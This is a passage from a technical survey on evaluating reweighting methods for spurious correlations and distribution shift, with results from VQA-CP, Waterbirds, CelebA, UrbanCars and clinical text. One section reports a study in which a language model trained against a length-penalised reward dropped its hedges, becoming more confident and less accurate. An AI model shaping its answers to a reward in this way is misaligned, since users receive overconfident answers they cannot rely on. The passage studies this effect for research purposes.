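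*Loss re-scaling VQA* (2020) comes closer to a direct test, because it weights the loss by how rare an answer is. An answer that makes up a share $a$ of the training answers to its type of question gets a weight of $(1-a)/a$. In an example with "how many" questions, "2" has an 80% share and a weight of 0.25, while "4" has a 4% share and a weight of 24. If there are only two possible answers and each example takes the weight of its correct answer, this formula swaps their shares, because $a \times (1-a)/a = 1-a$. The method then smooths the weights to keep training stable. After smoothing, an answer with a 10% share gets about 57% of the total weight instead of 90%, which is much closer to breaking the correlation (50%) than to reversing it.

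With these weights, the target accuracy of LXMERT, a pretrained network for images and text, rose from 51.78% to 66.40%. Its accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 73.06% to 69.76%. VQA v2 is more balanced than the source distribution of VQA-CP, so accuracy on that source distribution may have fallen further.

### Irrelevant cues that work as well as relevant ones

The explanation for a real gain can be wrong. HINT and SCR, two methods for VQA, train a network to be more sensitive to the parts of an image that people consider relevant to the question. Both improve accuracy on VQA-CP, and their developers took this as a sign that the network was making better use of the image.

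Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong cues. In one version, they reversed the importance scores, so that the network learned to look at irrelevant regions. In others, they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn every epoch. The target accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
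|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant regions | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The relevance of the cues made almost no difference to the overall score. All the versions also fitted the training data less well than the standard network, with training accuracies of 69.6% to 75.9% against its 84.0%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work as regularisers and help the network rely less on the training set's answer frequencies. They tested this with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a target accuracy of 48.9%. If meaningless cues work just as well, the meaning of the cues can't explain the gain, as with shuffled sample weights.

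The results by question type offer slightly more support for relevant cues. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where SCR scored 70.3% with relevant regions and 74.7% with random ones. On "other" questions, which are harder to guess, it scored 48.0% with relevant regions, 46.4% with irrelevant ones and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for the standard network. The relevant cues may have helped a little where the image matters most, although Shrestha and colleagues report significance tests only for the overall scores.

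*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that tests like these underestimate what good cues can do, because for many questions the relevant visual information is missing from the network's input. It also finds that in one dataset, more than half of the objects that a common cue-matching method marked as relevant were irrelevant. These findings are a good reason not to dismiss the idea of directing a network's attention, but they don't change the reading of the original gains, since random cues produced them too.

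### Scoring the same model twice, and selecting it elsewhere

The simplest safeguard is to score the same trained model on held-out data from both the source and the target. Retraining before measuring source accuracy produces a different model, and a method can behave differently when the label frequencies in its training data change. A fall in source accuracy shows the trade-off for the target gain, and a very large fall is a reason to look for a reversed correlation. A fall alone doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, since the robust classifier in the cow example also lost 15 points on the source.

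The target test set should not be used to choose the weights, the penalty or the stopping epoch. Picking the setting with the highest test score inflates the reported accuracy, even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true target accuracy of 80% and the test set has 1,000 examples. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 82.4% on average.

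Choosing settings by their target score does more damage when they differ in how far they reverse the correlation. Teney and colleagues report two penalty strengths for their regulariser, one chosen for the best overall target score and the other for the best target score on "other" questions. The first scores higher overall on the target (55.37% against 51.15%), but about five points lower on the source and 1.8 points lower on "other" questions in the target. Early stopping carries a similar risk, because inverted random guesses can beat a trained network, so the best epoch on the target may come before the network has learned much. Teney and colleagues criticise selection on the target test set but also use it, reporting each model at its best epoch there. That is reasonable for showing how far people can push the score, but it makes their figures optimistic.

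To claim accuracy on one known target, it is enough to split the labelled target examples into one set for choosing the model and another for the final score. A claim of robustness to an unknown shift requires choosing the model without using the target at all, for example by its accuracy on held-out source data that has been reweighted to break the correlation. Several of the VQA studies used ordinary held-out source data and reported that it was suitable for tuning or for deciding when to stop training, although it can't predict target accuracy.

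### Correcting for label frequencies alone

A reweighted model should beat a baseline that knows only how common each label is in the target. This baseline needs no retraining. It takes the unweighted model's probabilities, multiplies each by the ratio of that label's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, and rescales them to add up to one:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

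For example, 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds. If the target has equal numbers of both types of bird, the correction multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 0.77/0.23 ≈ 3.35. A 40% probability of "waterbird" then becomes 69%, which changes the predicted label. If the reweighted model does no better than the corrected one, label frequencies alone can explain its gain. The correction works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and the target frequencies have to come from data outside the test set.

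When the overall label frequencies stay the same, this correction does nothing, so a model that reverses a spurious correlation will beat it easily. A stricter baseline corrects the frequencies separately for each value $s$ of the spurious feature (each question type in VQA-CP), using $q(y \mid s)/p(y \mid s)$. A reweighted model that only matches this stricter baseline may have learned only how often each label occurs with each value of the spurious feature in the target.

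### Locating the gain by group

Target accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it is possible to calculate how much each group contributes to a gain. If $q_g$ is group $g$'s share of the target, the difference between the weighted model $w$ and the unweighted model $u$ is

$$\text{Acc}_q(w) - \text{Acc}_q(u) = \sum_g q_g\,\big[\text{Acc}_g(w) - \text{Acc}_g(u)\big]$$

The following numbers are invented. Two reweighted models, A and B, have the same accuracy on a target where most animals stand on the unusual background:

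| Group | Share of target | Unweighted | Model A | Model B | Contribution to A's gain | Contribution to B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 10% | 96% | 90% | 50% | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| Cow on sand | 40% | 50% | 78% | 88% | +11.2 | +15.2 |
| Camel on sand | 10% | 94% | 88% | 44% | −0.6 | −5.0 |
| Camel on grass | 40% | 40% | 74% | 85% | +13.6 | +18.0 |
| All | 100% | 55.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% | +23.6 | +23.6 |

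Model A does much better than the unweighted model on the unusual backgrounds and only slightly worse on the usual ones. It still recognises cows more accurately on grass than on sand, so it still relies partly on the background. Model B does much worse on the usual backgrounds, which suggests that it associates each class with its unusual background. If each usual combination makes up 45% of the source and each unusual one 5%, the unweighted model has a source accuracy of 90%, model A 87.7% and model B about 51%.

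The same calculation is possible for VQA-CP. The published scores imply that yes/no questions make up about 29% of the target, number questions 15% and other questions 56%. The gains in percentage points are:

| Question type | Regulariser, change in accuracy | Contribution | Reweighted LXMERT, change in accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | +40.9 | +11.9 | +33.1 | +9.6 |
| Number | +29.4 | +4.5 | +31.9 | +4.9 |
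| Other | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| All | | +16.5 | | +14.6 |

In both cases, over half of the questions contributed almost nothing to the gain. The results for LXMERT in *Loss re-scaling VQA* fit the explanation that the weights mainly changed how often the model gives each answer. They don't prove it, because the reweighted model answered 59.06% of number questions correctly, about ten percentage points more than inverted guessing. The same model's score on held-out VQA-CP training questions would help show whether this explanation is right.

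Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on "other" questions, which are hard to get right by guessing. When they trained and tested their regulariser on these questions alone, a moderate penalty raised target accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered source accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. They take a small target gain with a small source loss as a sign of better generalisation. It may be one, but the model lost slightly more on the source than it gained on the target, and they chose both the penalty and the epoch by the target score. An earlier method in the same comparison, which trains on counterfactual examples (altered versions of ordinary ones), gained about 1.4 points on both source and target, which a trade between the two distributions can't explain.

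### Target examples that resemble the source

Groups are useful when the spurious feature is known. We can also divide the target by whether the source contains similar inputs. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, divided three variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in this way. They estimated $p(x)/q(x)$ for each target image with a source-or-target classifier, calibrated so that its probabilities matched the actual frequencies. They counted an image as resembling the source if it was at least a fifth as likely under the source as under the target. To avoid scoring images that the classifier had trained on, they split each target dataset into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine.

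One study examined when pre-training on other data makes a model more robust. On a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions, pre-trained models had a much larger advantage on images unlike the source data than on images resembling it. The researchers' explanation is that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but doesn't remove biases in its training data.

For reweighting, the opposite pattern is more likely, because weights can only change how much each source example counts in training. Accurate weights should produce a gain on target images that resemble the source, so such a gain is little evidence of how the model would perform on new kinds of input. A gain on target images unlike the source could mean that the model now uses a feature that also works on them, such as the animal's shape. But stronger regularisation could have the same effect, so the models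 trained with shuffled weights are a useful comparison here too.

Sometimes one part of the target is very small. Only 162 of the roughly 50,900 sketches resembled the source, and an accuracy of 50% on 162 images has a 95% interval of almost 8 points either way. The two parts also tend to differ in difficulty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked for this by reweighting the images unlike the source to make them as hard for ordinary models as the images resembling it. On both the sketches and the renditions, the advantage of pre-training shrank but remained large.

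They also compared which examples each method corrected, meaning those that the baseline usually gets wrong and the new model usually gets right. One method was a form of reweighting that retrained a network's last layer on satellite images from different regions and years, with equal total weight for each region. The examples it corrected overlapped little with those that pre-training corrected, and using both methods corrected most of the examples in each set. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether two methods with similar gains are fixing the same problems.

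Their measure of the advantage, effective robustness, is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that a trend line for ordinary models predicts from the model's source accuracy. It can be misleading for reweighted models, because a model can raise it by getting worse on the source. In the invented example, model B would have higher effective robustness than model A because it has the same target accuracy and much lower source accuracy.

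### Input shift and label-given-input shift

Weights based only on the inputs can't correct a change in the label probabilities, so it helps to know which kind of shift is behind a drop in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for estimating how much each kind contributes to a difference in performance. The method compares the source and target on a shared distribution of inputs. Its density is proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target input densities, so it is small wherever inputs are rare in either one.

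The method again uses a source-or-target classifier, trained on samples of equal size, and its probability $c(x)$ that an input comes from the target. Giving each source example a weight of $c(x)$, and each target example a weight of $1-c(x)$, makes both samples resemble the shared distribution. Unlike importance weights, these can't exceed 1. The user then calculates four accuracies: $A_p$ on the source, $A_{s,p}$ on the source examples weighted to the shared inputs, $A_{s,q}$ on the target examples weighted in the same way, and $A_q$ on the target. The total change is

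$$A_q - A_p = (A_{s,p} - A_p) + (A_{s,q} - A_{s,p}) + (A_q - A_{s,q})$$

The middle term compares the same inputs under source labels and under target labels, so it measures the effect of label-given-input shift. The other two terms measure the effect of input shift. The first is large if the shared inputs are harder than the average source input, and the last is large if the target has hard inputs that are rare in the source.

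Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict from census data whether somebody has a job. They created three shifts and tried a remedy for each:

| Shift | Drop from source to shared inputs | Drop from label-given-input shift | Drop from shared inputs to target | Remedy | Target accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education missing | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
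| Only people up to 25 in the source | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data from all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 in the source | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight | 69% → 80% |

The drops are in percentage points, with bootstrap standard errors of at most one point. (A bootstrap repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data.) In the first case, people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of being employed in the two states, because education levels differed. Weights based on those characteristics could not have fixed this. In the last case, the labels depended on the inputs in the same way in the source and the target, and the source contained people of all ages, so reweighting was a sensible remedy. Yet the larger of the two input terms was the drop from shared inputs to target, which Cai and colleagues associate with collecting new data. They note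 that the division between the two terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to add them together and check separately whether the source covers the target.

To interpret a gain from reweighting, the user can run the decomposition on both the weighted and unweighted models and compare the terms. A large positive label-given-input term for the weighted model is a warning sign, because it means the model does better with the target's labels than with the source's for the same inputs. In the cow example with 5% agreement, the classifier that reverses the background scores 90 points higher on the target than on the source, and the label-given-input term accounts for 81 of those points. This term is zero for the classifier that uses the shape.

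The decomposition also works with a network's learned features instead of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues used this to study DANN, a method that trains a network to find features whose distribution is the same in the source and the target. On satellite images, an unweighted network lost 7.4 points from source to target, all of it from input shift. DANN was no more accurate on the target. It lost about 7.0 points, 5.3 of them from label-given-feature shift, so matching the features had mostly replaced one kind of shift with another. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods that match input distributions also generalised poorly on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with very little target data. The paper suggests that these methods often align spurious attributes such as the background.

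As a test of robustness, the method is limited to comparing one pair of distributions at a time, and it needs labelled examples from both. It applies to average losses, so it can't decompose worst-group accuracy. It also fails if the source and target have no inputs in common. If the user replaces the inputs with the labels in the calculation, the method measures the effect of a change in label frequencies instead.

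### Seeds and intervals

A difference of a point or two on the target may be due to chance, either in the choice of test examples or in training. When two models answer the same test examples, only those on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If the weighted model corrects $b$ of the unweighted model's errors and makes $c$ new ones on $n$ examples, the gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

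$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 140 corrections and 90 new errors on 2,000 examples, the gain is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 4.0. This interval treats the two trained models as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. The models trained with different seeds to compare predictions can also be used to measure this variation. Resampling both the seeds and the test examples gives one interval that accounts for the variation from both.

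Studies often leave these figures out. Teney and colleagues recommend averaging small improvements over several seeds, but a NeurIPS reviewer (2020) asked them to report statistical significance for their own main comparison. Shrestha and colleagues averaged their results over five runs and also measured how often two versions of a method were both right or both wrong on a question. For HINT, versions with relevant and with meaningless cues matched in this way on 90% to 92% of questions, while each matched the standard network on 82% to 84%. This overlap is stronger evidence of a common cause than equal accuracy alone. But two HINT versions with meaningless cues matched on 94% to 97%, so the relevant cues probably did change some answers.

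Intervals are especially important for the accuracy of each group, because each group has fewer examples than the whole target. On a group of 50 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, so a large loss could go undetected.

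## Testing on shifts the weights were not fitted to

Models A and B in the invented example both scored 78.6% on the target, although B had reversed the link between animal and background. More seeds or narrower intervals wouldn't separate them, because they are equally accurate there. A claim of robustness covers a set of distributions, so it needs scores from several of them, including some that didn't influence the choice of weights.

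### Varying the correlation

The cheapest test varies how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and plots accuracy against it. If the test set has group labels and contains every group, this takes no new data. Let $A_{\text{usual}}$ be a model's accuracy on animals with their usual background and $A_{\text{unusual}}$ its accuracy on the rest. When a share $a$ of the backgrounds agree with the label, and nothing changes within the groups, the accuracy is

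$$\text{Acc}(a) = a\,A_{\text{usual}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{unusual}}$$

This is a straight line with slope $A_{\text{usual}} - A_{\text{unusual}}$. For the models in the invented example, it gives:

| Model | 90% agreement (source) | 50% | 20% (target) | 0% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 90.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | +50 |
| Model A | 87.7% | 82.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% | +13 |
| Model B | 51.0% | 66.8% | 78.6% | 86.5% | −39.5 |

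A model that relies on the background loses accuracy as agreement falls. If the weights have removed that reliance, the line is flat, and if they have reversed it, accuracy rises as agreement falls. The lines for A and B cross at the target, which is why their target scores were the same. A flat line isn't enough for robustness, since a coin flip also produces one. The lowest accuracy on the line also matters, and it is always at one end.

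The range of test shifts has to include reversed correlations. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows why with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. Standard methods had high accuracy on test sets where the correlation was +90% or +80% but poor accuracy where it was −90%, so testing on only the first two would have missed the failure.

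*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a current tool for such sweeps. It deals with provenance shift, a change in the correlation between the label and the data's source. Suppose a model looks for mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals, one of which deliberately chose patients whose notes were likely to contain them. The model may learn to treat that hospital's writing style as a sign of drug abuse. It will then find too many cases when the hospital starts sending ordinary notes.

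The toolkit measures the correlation by the ratio of the positive rates at the two sources, on a logarithmic scale (base 10):

$$\log \alpha = \log \frac{P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is the source of the text. Tan and colleagues trained at −0.6, where 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other were positive. They tested from −1 to 1, or from about 9% and 91% positive to the reverse, while keeping each label and each source at half of the texts. A change in label frequencies therefore can't explain any drop.

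The tests used three datasets: clinical notes labelled for drug abuse, hospital notes labelled for mortality, and online posts labelled for hate speech. On each, the unweighted model's worst-group accuracy fell almost linearly as the correlation moved away from its training value, with $R^2$ values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. If each group had contained one label from one source, as on Waterbirds, resampling would have changed its accuracy only by chance. The trend suggests that the groups were broader, and that the worst-group figures shouldn't be read as a minimum over all mixtures.

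At a correlation of +0.6, the exact reverse of training, worst-group accuracy was:

| Training | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Just Train Twice | 87% | 38% | 49% | 58% |

Simple balancing worked best, and group DRO, which did well on Waterbirds, gained nothing on average. Every method had 16 random searches for its settings and five final runs, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for these results than usual. Even with balancing, the mortality model had a worst-group accuracy below 50%, so this kind of relative gain falls short of robustness. Unweighted training still did poorly when it was stopped at the point where it scored best on the reversed test set.

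Tan and colleagues trained with the correlation in one direction only. They recommend repeating the sweep with the opposite training correlation, because texts from one source may be harder to classify than those from the other.

### Searching for the worst shift

A sweep covers one correlation that the tester already suspects. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) use only source data to search for the most harmful combination of small changes in many features at once.

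One example is a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. The order itself is evidence of disease, because doctors test people who seem ill, but a new testing policy could change how strong that evidence is. If $\eta$ is the log-odds that a doctor orders the test for a given kind of patient, the shifted log-odds are $\eta + \delta$. A separate $\delta$ for sick and healthy patients allows the policy to affect them differently. Whoever evaluates the model sets a limit $\lambda$ on the overall size of the changes, $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \lambda$. Without a limit, the worst policy for the model would test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is unrealistic.

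Each choice of $\delta$ corresponds to importance weights on the test data. For a test order $O$ (1 if the doctor ordered it, 0 if not), the weight is

$$w_\delta = e^{\delta O}\,\frac{1+e^{\eta}}{1+e^{\eta+\delta}}$$

The weighted average of the model's losses then estimates its loss under the new policy, without retraining. Searching many values of $\delta$ for the highest estimated loss is unreliable, because large weights make the estimates noisy. The search tends to pick a shift that happens to put a lot of weight on a few misclassified examples.

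Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the source by a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The vector $g$ and matrix $H$ come from covariances between the loss and the features on source data, so the method doesn't need the weights. Standard algorithms can find the maximum quickly. For a single binary feature $W$ with the same shift for everyone, $g$ is the covariance between the loss and $W$, and $H$ is the covariance between the loss and $(W - \mathbb{E}[W])^2$.

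The approximation is useful for finding small shifts but unreliable for large ones, as the cow example shows. Let $W$ be 1 when the background agrees with the label, which happens in 95% of source photographs. The background classifier is wrong whenever $W$ is 0, so $g = -0.0475$ and $H \approx 0.0428$. Lowering the log-odds of agreement by 1 reduces agreement to 87.5%, so the true error is 12.5%, and the approximation gives 11.9%. Lowering them by 5.89 reduces agreement to 5%, so the true error is 95%, but the approximation gives an impossible 107%.

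Their main experiment used a classifier that predicts gender from a photograph of a face. They generated artificial faces with a network trained on CelebA, which meant that they could also produce images from any shifted distribution and check the estimates. The search could change 31 probabilities, such as how often older women are bald. With $\lambda = 2$, over 100 simulated validation sets, the two kinds of search found the following:

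| Search | Accuracy on the source | Estimated accuracy under the shift it found | True accuracy under that shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 91.2% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Direct search over weights | 91.2% | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The direct search found a milder shift and overstated its damage by almost seven points. Anyone who searches over weights should choose the shift on one half of the test data and estimate its effect on the other half.

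In a typical shift from the quadratic search, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, the share of young men who were bald fell from 37.8% to 21.4%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of these changes is dramatic, but together they reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. With $\lambda = 8$, the average drop in accuracy was 23 points.

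This search can show that a reweighted model relies on features the weights ignored. But it covers only recorded features, and it assumes that images with the same recorded features will look the same in the target. If the birds on land in the target are a different species, no weighting of the old test images will represent them.

### Changing the minority group itself

Group reweighting has the same limitation. It relies heavily on a few minority examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, and assumes they are typical of the group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by changing which examples of the smallest group appear in training and testing.

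In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men. They kept only blond men without glasses in the training set and only blond men with glasses in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test and on the changed one:

| Method | Ordinary CelebA | Blond men with glasses | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDE (starts from balanced data and gradually adds the rest) | 91.0% | 56.3% | −34.7 |
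| Hierarchical method | 90.4% | 72.1% | −18.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | −29.5 |
| LISA (trains on mixtures of pairs of images) | 89.3% | 60.6% | −28.7 |
| DFR (retrains the last layer on balanced data) | 80.7% | 50.3% | −30.4 |

PDE had the best score on the ordinary test, by 0.6 points, but its score fell the most on the changed test. Its results on the changed test had a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs, so the order of PDE, LISA and group DRO is uncertain, although the scores clearly collapsed in general. The collapse barely showed in average accuracy. PDE's average fell only from 92.0% to 91.6%, because the average weights each group by its share of the training set, and blond men are about 1% of that set.

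Reweighting couldn't help because the training set had no blond men with glasses to upweight, which violates the overlap condition. Glasses may have become a new spurious feature, since every man with glasses in training had dark hair.

Jo and colleagues propose a hierarchical method designed to prepare the classifier for unseen examples. It updates the group weights as group DRO does, but before each update it moves the example's features (the inputs to the network's last layer) in the direction that raises the loss. The maximum distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group of $n_g$ examples, so smaller groups get a larger safety margin. The drop was half as large as with PDE, but 18 points is still a large drop.

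Part of every drop may come from having fewer blond men to train on, rather than from the change in their appearance. Removing the same number of blond men at random, and testing on those with and without glasses, would separate the two effects.

On Waterbirds, the corresponding test used waterfowl on land for training and seabirds on land for testing. The change of species lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy, but a labelling error hid the drop. The ordinary dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and with those labels group DRO scored 90.6% on the ordinary test, below its 91.7% on the seabird test. With corrected labels, it scored 94.1% on the ordinary test.

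### A second spurious feature

Breaking one correlation leaves any others in place. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars benchmark to test for this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture has two spurious features, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Each feature agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both therefore agree with it in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000 training images.

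Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls below its source level when only the background is unusual, when only the object is unusual, and when both are. They measure these cases separately because worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the last one and can miss changes in the other two. Each case covers only about 125 of the 500 test images, so small differences between methods mean little.

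They conclude that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increase reliance on another. But a widening gap doesn't prove this. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that breaking one correlation can lower accuracy on a group even if the model relies on the other shortcut exactly as much as before.

To see how, add an object to the cow example, usually a fence for cows and a palm tree for camels. It agrees with the label in 85% of photographs, so it contributes log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 to the log-odds, compared with 1.39 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. (As before, the features are independent given the label.) Now suppose that weights break the link between object and label, reducing its contribution to zero. The best classifier's accuracy changes as follows:

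| Background | Object | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 100% | 100% |
| Usual | Unusual | 80% | 100% |
| Unusual | Usual | 80% | 0% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0% | 0% |

For a cow on sand beside a fence, the shape and the fence together used to outweigh the sand, since 1.39 + 1.73 is slightly more than 2.94. Without the fence, the sand outweighs the shape. The background contributes as much as before, but the object no longer compensates for it. A tester who measured only the effect of unusual objects would report a complete success.

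Alavi proves for a linear model of this kind that breaking more correlations never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, although it can severely lower the accuracy of other groups. The proof concerns edits that randomise a feature, but accurate correlation-breaking weights have the same effect on the data in this example. The model classifies every combination correctly once the core feature outweighs all the remaining spurious features together, provided the shape itself is not misleading. In simulations, 98.4% of the predicted falls in group accuracy occurred. Only 35% did when half of the training inputs were edited, so the effect may be much less clear when a correlation is only partly broken.

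Li and colleagues found a second spurious feature in ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, while none of the validation pictures of cartons do. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered the accuracy of a standard network (ResNet-50) from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models they tested.

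Training a network on pictures with altered textures is a known way to reduce its reliance on texture. Adding the watermark raised the accuracy of a network trained this way by 52 points on cartons, compared with 40 for the standard network, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark. But each ImageNet class has only 50 validation pictures, so the difference amounts to six pictures. The watermark also lowered this network's overall accuracy by less, 17.3 points instead of 26.7, though from a lower starting point of 60.1%. The evidence that removing texture cues increased reliance on the watermark is therefore mixed.

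It makes sense to test every combination of the labelled spurious features and report the results for each, before and after weighting. This can't rule out reliance on spurious features that nobody has thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that avoiding known shortcuts doesn't show that a model uses meaningful features.

### Bias substitution in reward models

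A similar problem arises when developers correct the reward models that they use to train language models. These reward models often favour long answers, so a common remedy is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model to earn high rewards, subtracting up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They ran each penalty strength with four seeds:

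| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which points to the penalty as the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score it poorly, a model penalized for length drops the hedges first. That fits the rise in confidence, but it may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, since shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons.

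They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. Across all answers, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models ended up tending to give shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers. The correlation across all answers did not show this overcorrection, much as a single target score did not show model B's.

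Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed evaluation set can always distinguish a successful correction to a reward from one that shifts the reward's reliance to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training against the corrected reward produces new answers, which may not resemble those in the fixed set. They recommend evaluating the newly trained model's answers and measuring other known biases in them. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to show that it had succeeded rather than shifted reliance to another feature. An ordinary classifier doesn't create its own inputs, so the proof doesn't apply to most reweighted classifiers, though the advice to measure features other than the corrected one still applies.

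### Effective robustness

A model may do better on a shifted test set only because it is more accurate overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on the source and 75% on the target, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the target, but its accuracy drops 14 points from source to target, compared with 5 for the first.

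To separate robustness from general accuracy, they use effective robustness, the measure that Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied to pre-training. If $\beta(x)$ is the target accuracy that the trend line predicts from a source accuracy of $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{target}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)\big)$$

The line is straight when both accuracies are plotted on a log-odds scale. Suppose the shift lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.8 (an invented figure). The first model's source accuracy of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the line predicts log-odds of 0.59, or 64.2%. Its effective robustness is 75 − 64.2 = 10.8 points. The second model's predicted accuracy is 80.2%, and its effective robustness is −4.2 points.

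A method can raise effective robustness by lowering source accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in target accuracy when the method is applied to a model. A useful method should improve both. On video frames, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on the shifted test than ordinary networks.

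Reweighting often lowers source accuracy, so it should be tested for both effective and relative robustness. Measuring effective robustness requires many unweighted models of different sizes and training lengths, to fit the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted this line to 78 standard models, and the fit was almost perfect on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. Few of the 204 models in their study were both effectively and relatively robust to natural shifts, and the main exceptions had trained on much more data. Other shifts may follow a different trend, so a line fitted for one target can't be assumed to hold for another.

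### When source and target accuracy rise together

If models that are more accurate before a shift are also more accurate after it, the simplest advice is to build a more accurate model. This trend has also encouraged the view that ordinary training is good enough. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned unweighted training matched the best results.

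Salaudeen and colleagues' objection that popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations applies to these rising lines too. In the cow example, models could differ in the share of photographs for which they follow the background rather than the shape. As that share rises from 0% to 100%, source accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. On a target with 5% agreement, accuracy falls from 80% to 5%, so the line slopes steeply down. On a target with 85% agreement, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, so the line slopes up, even though the models at the top rely most on the background.

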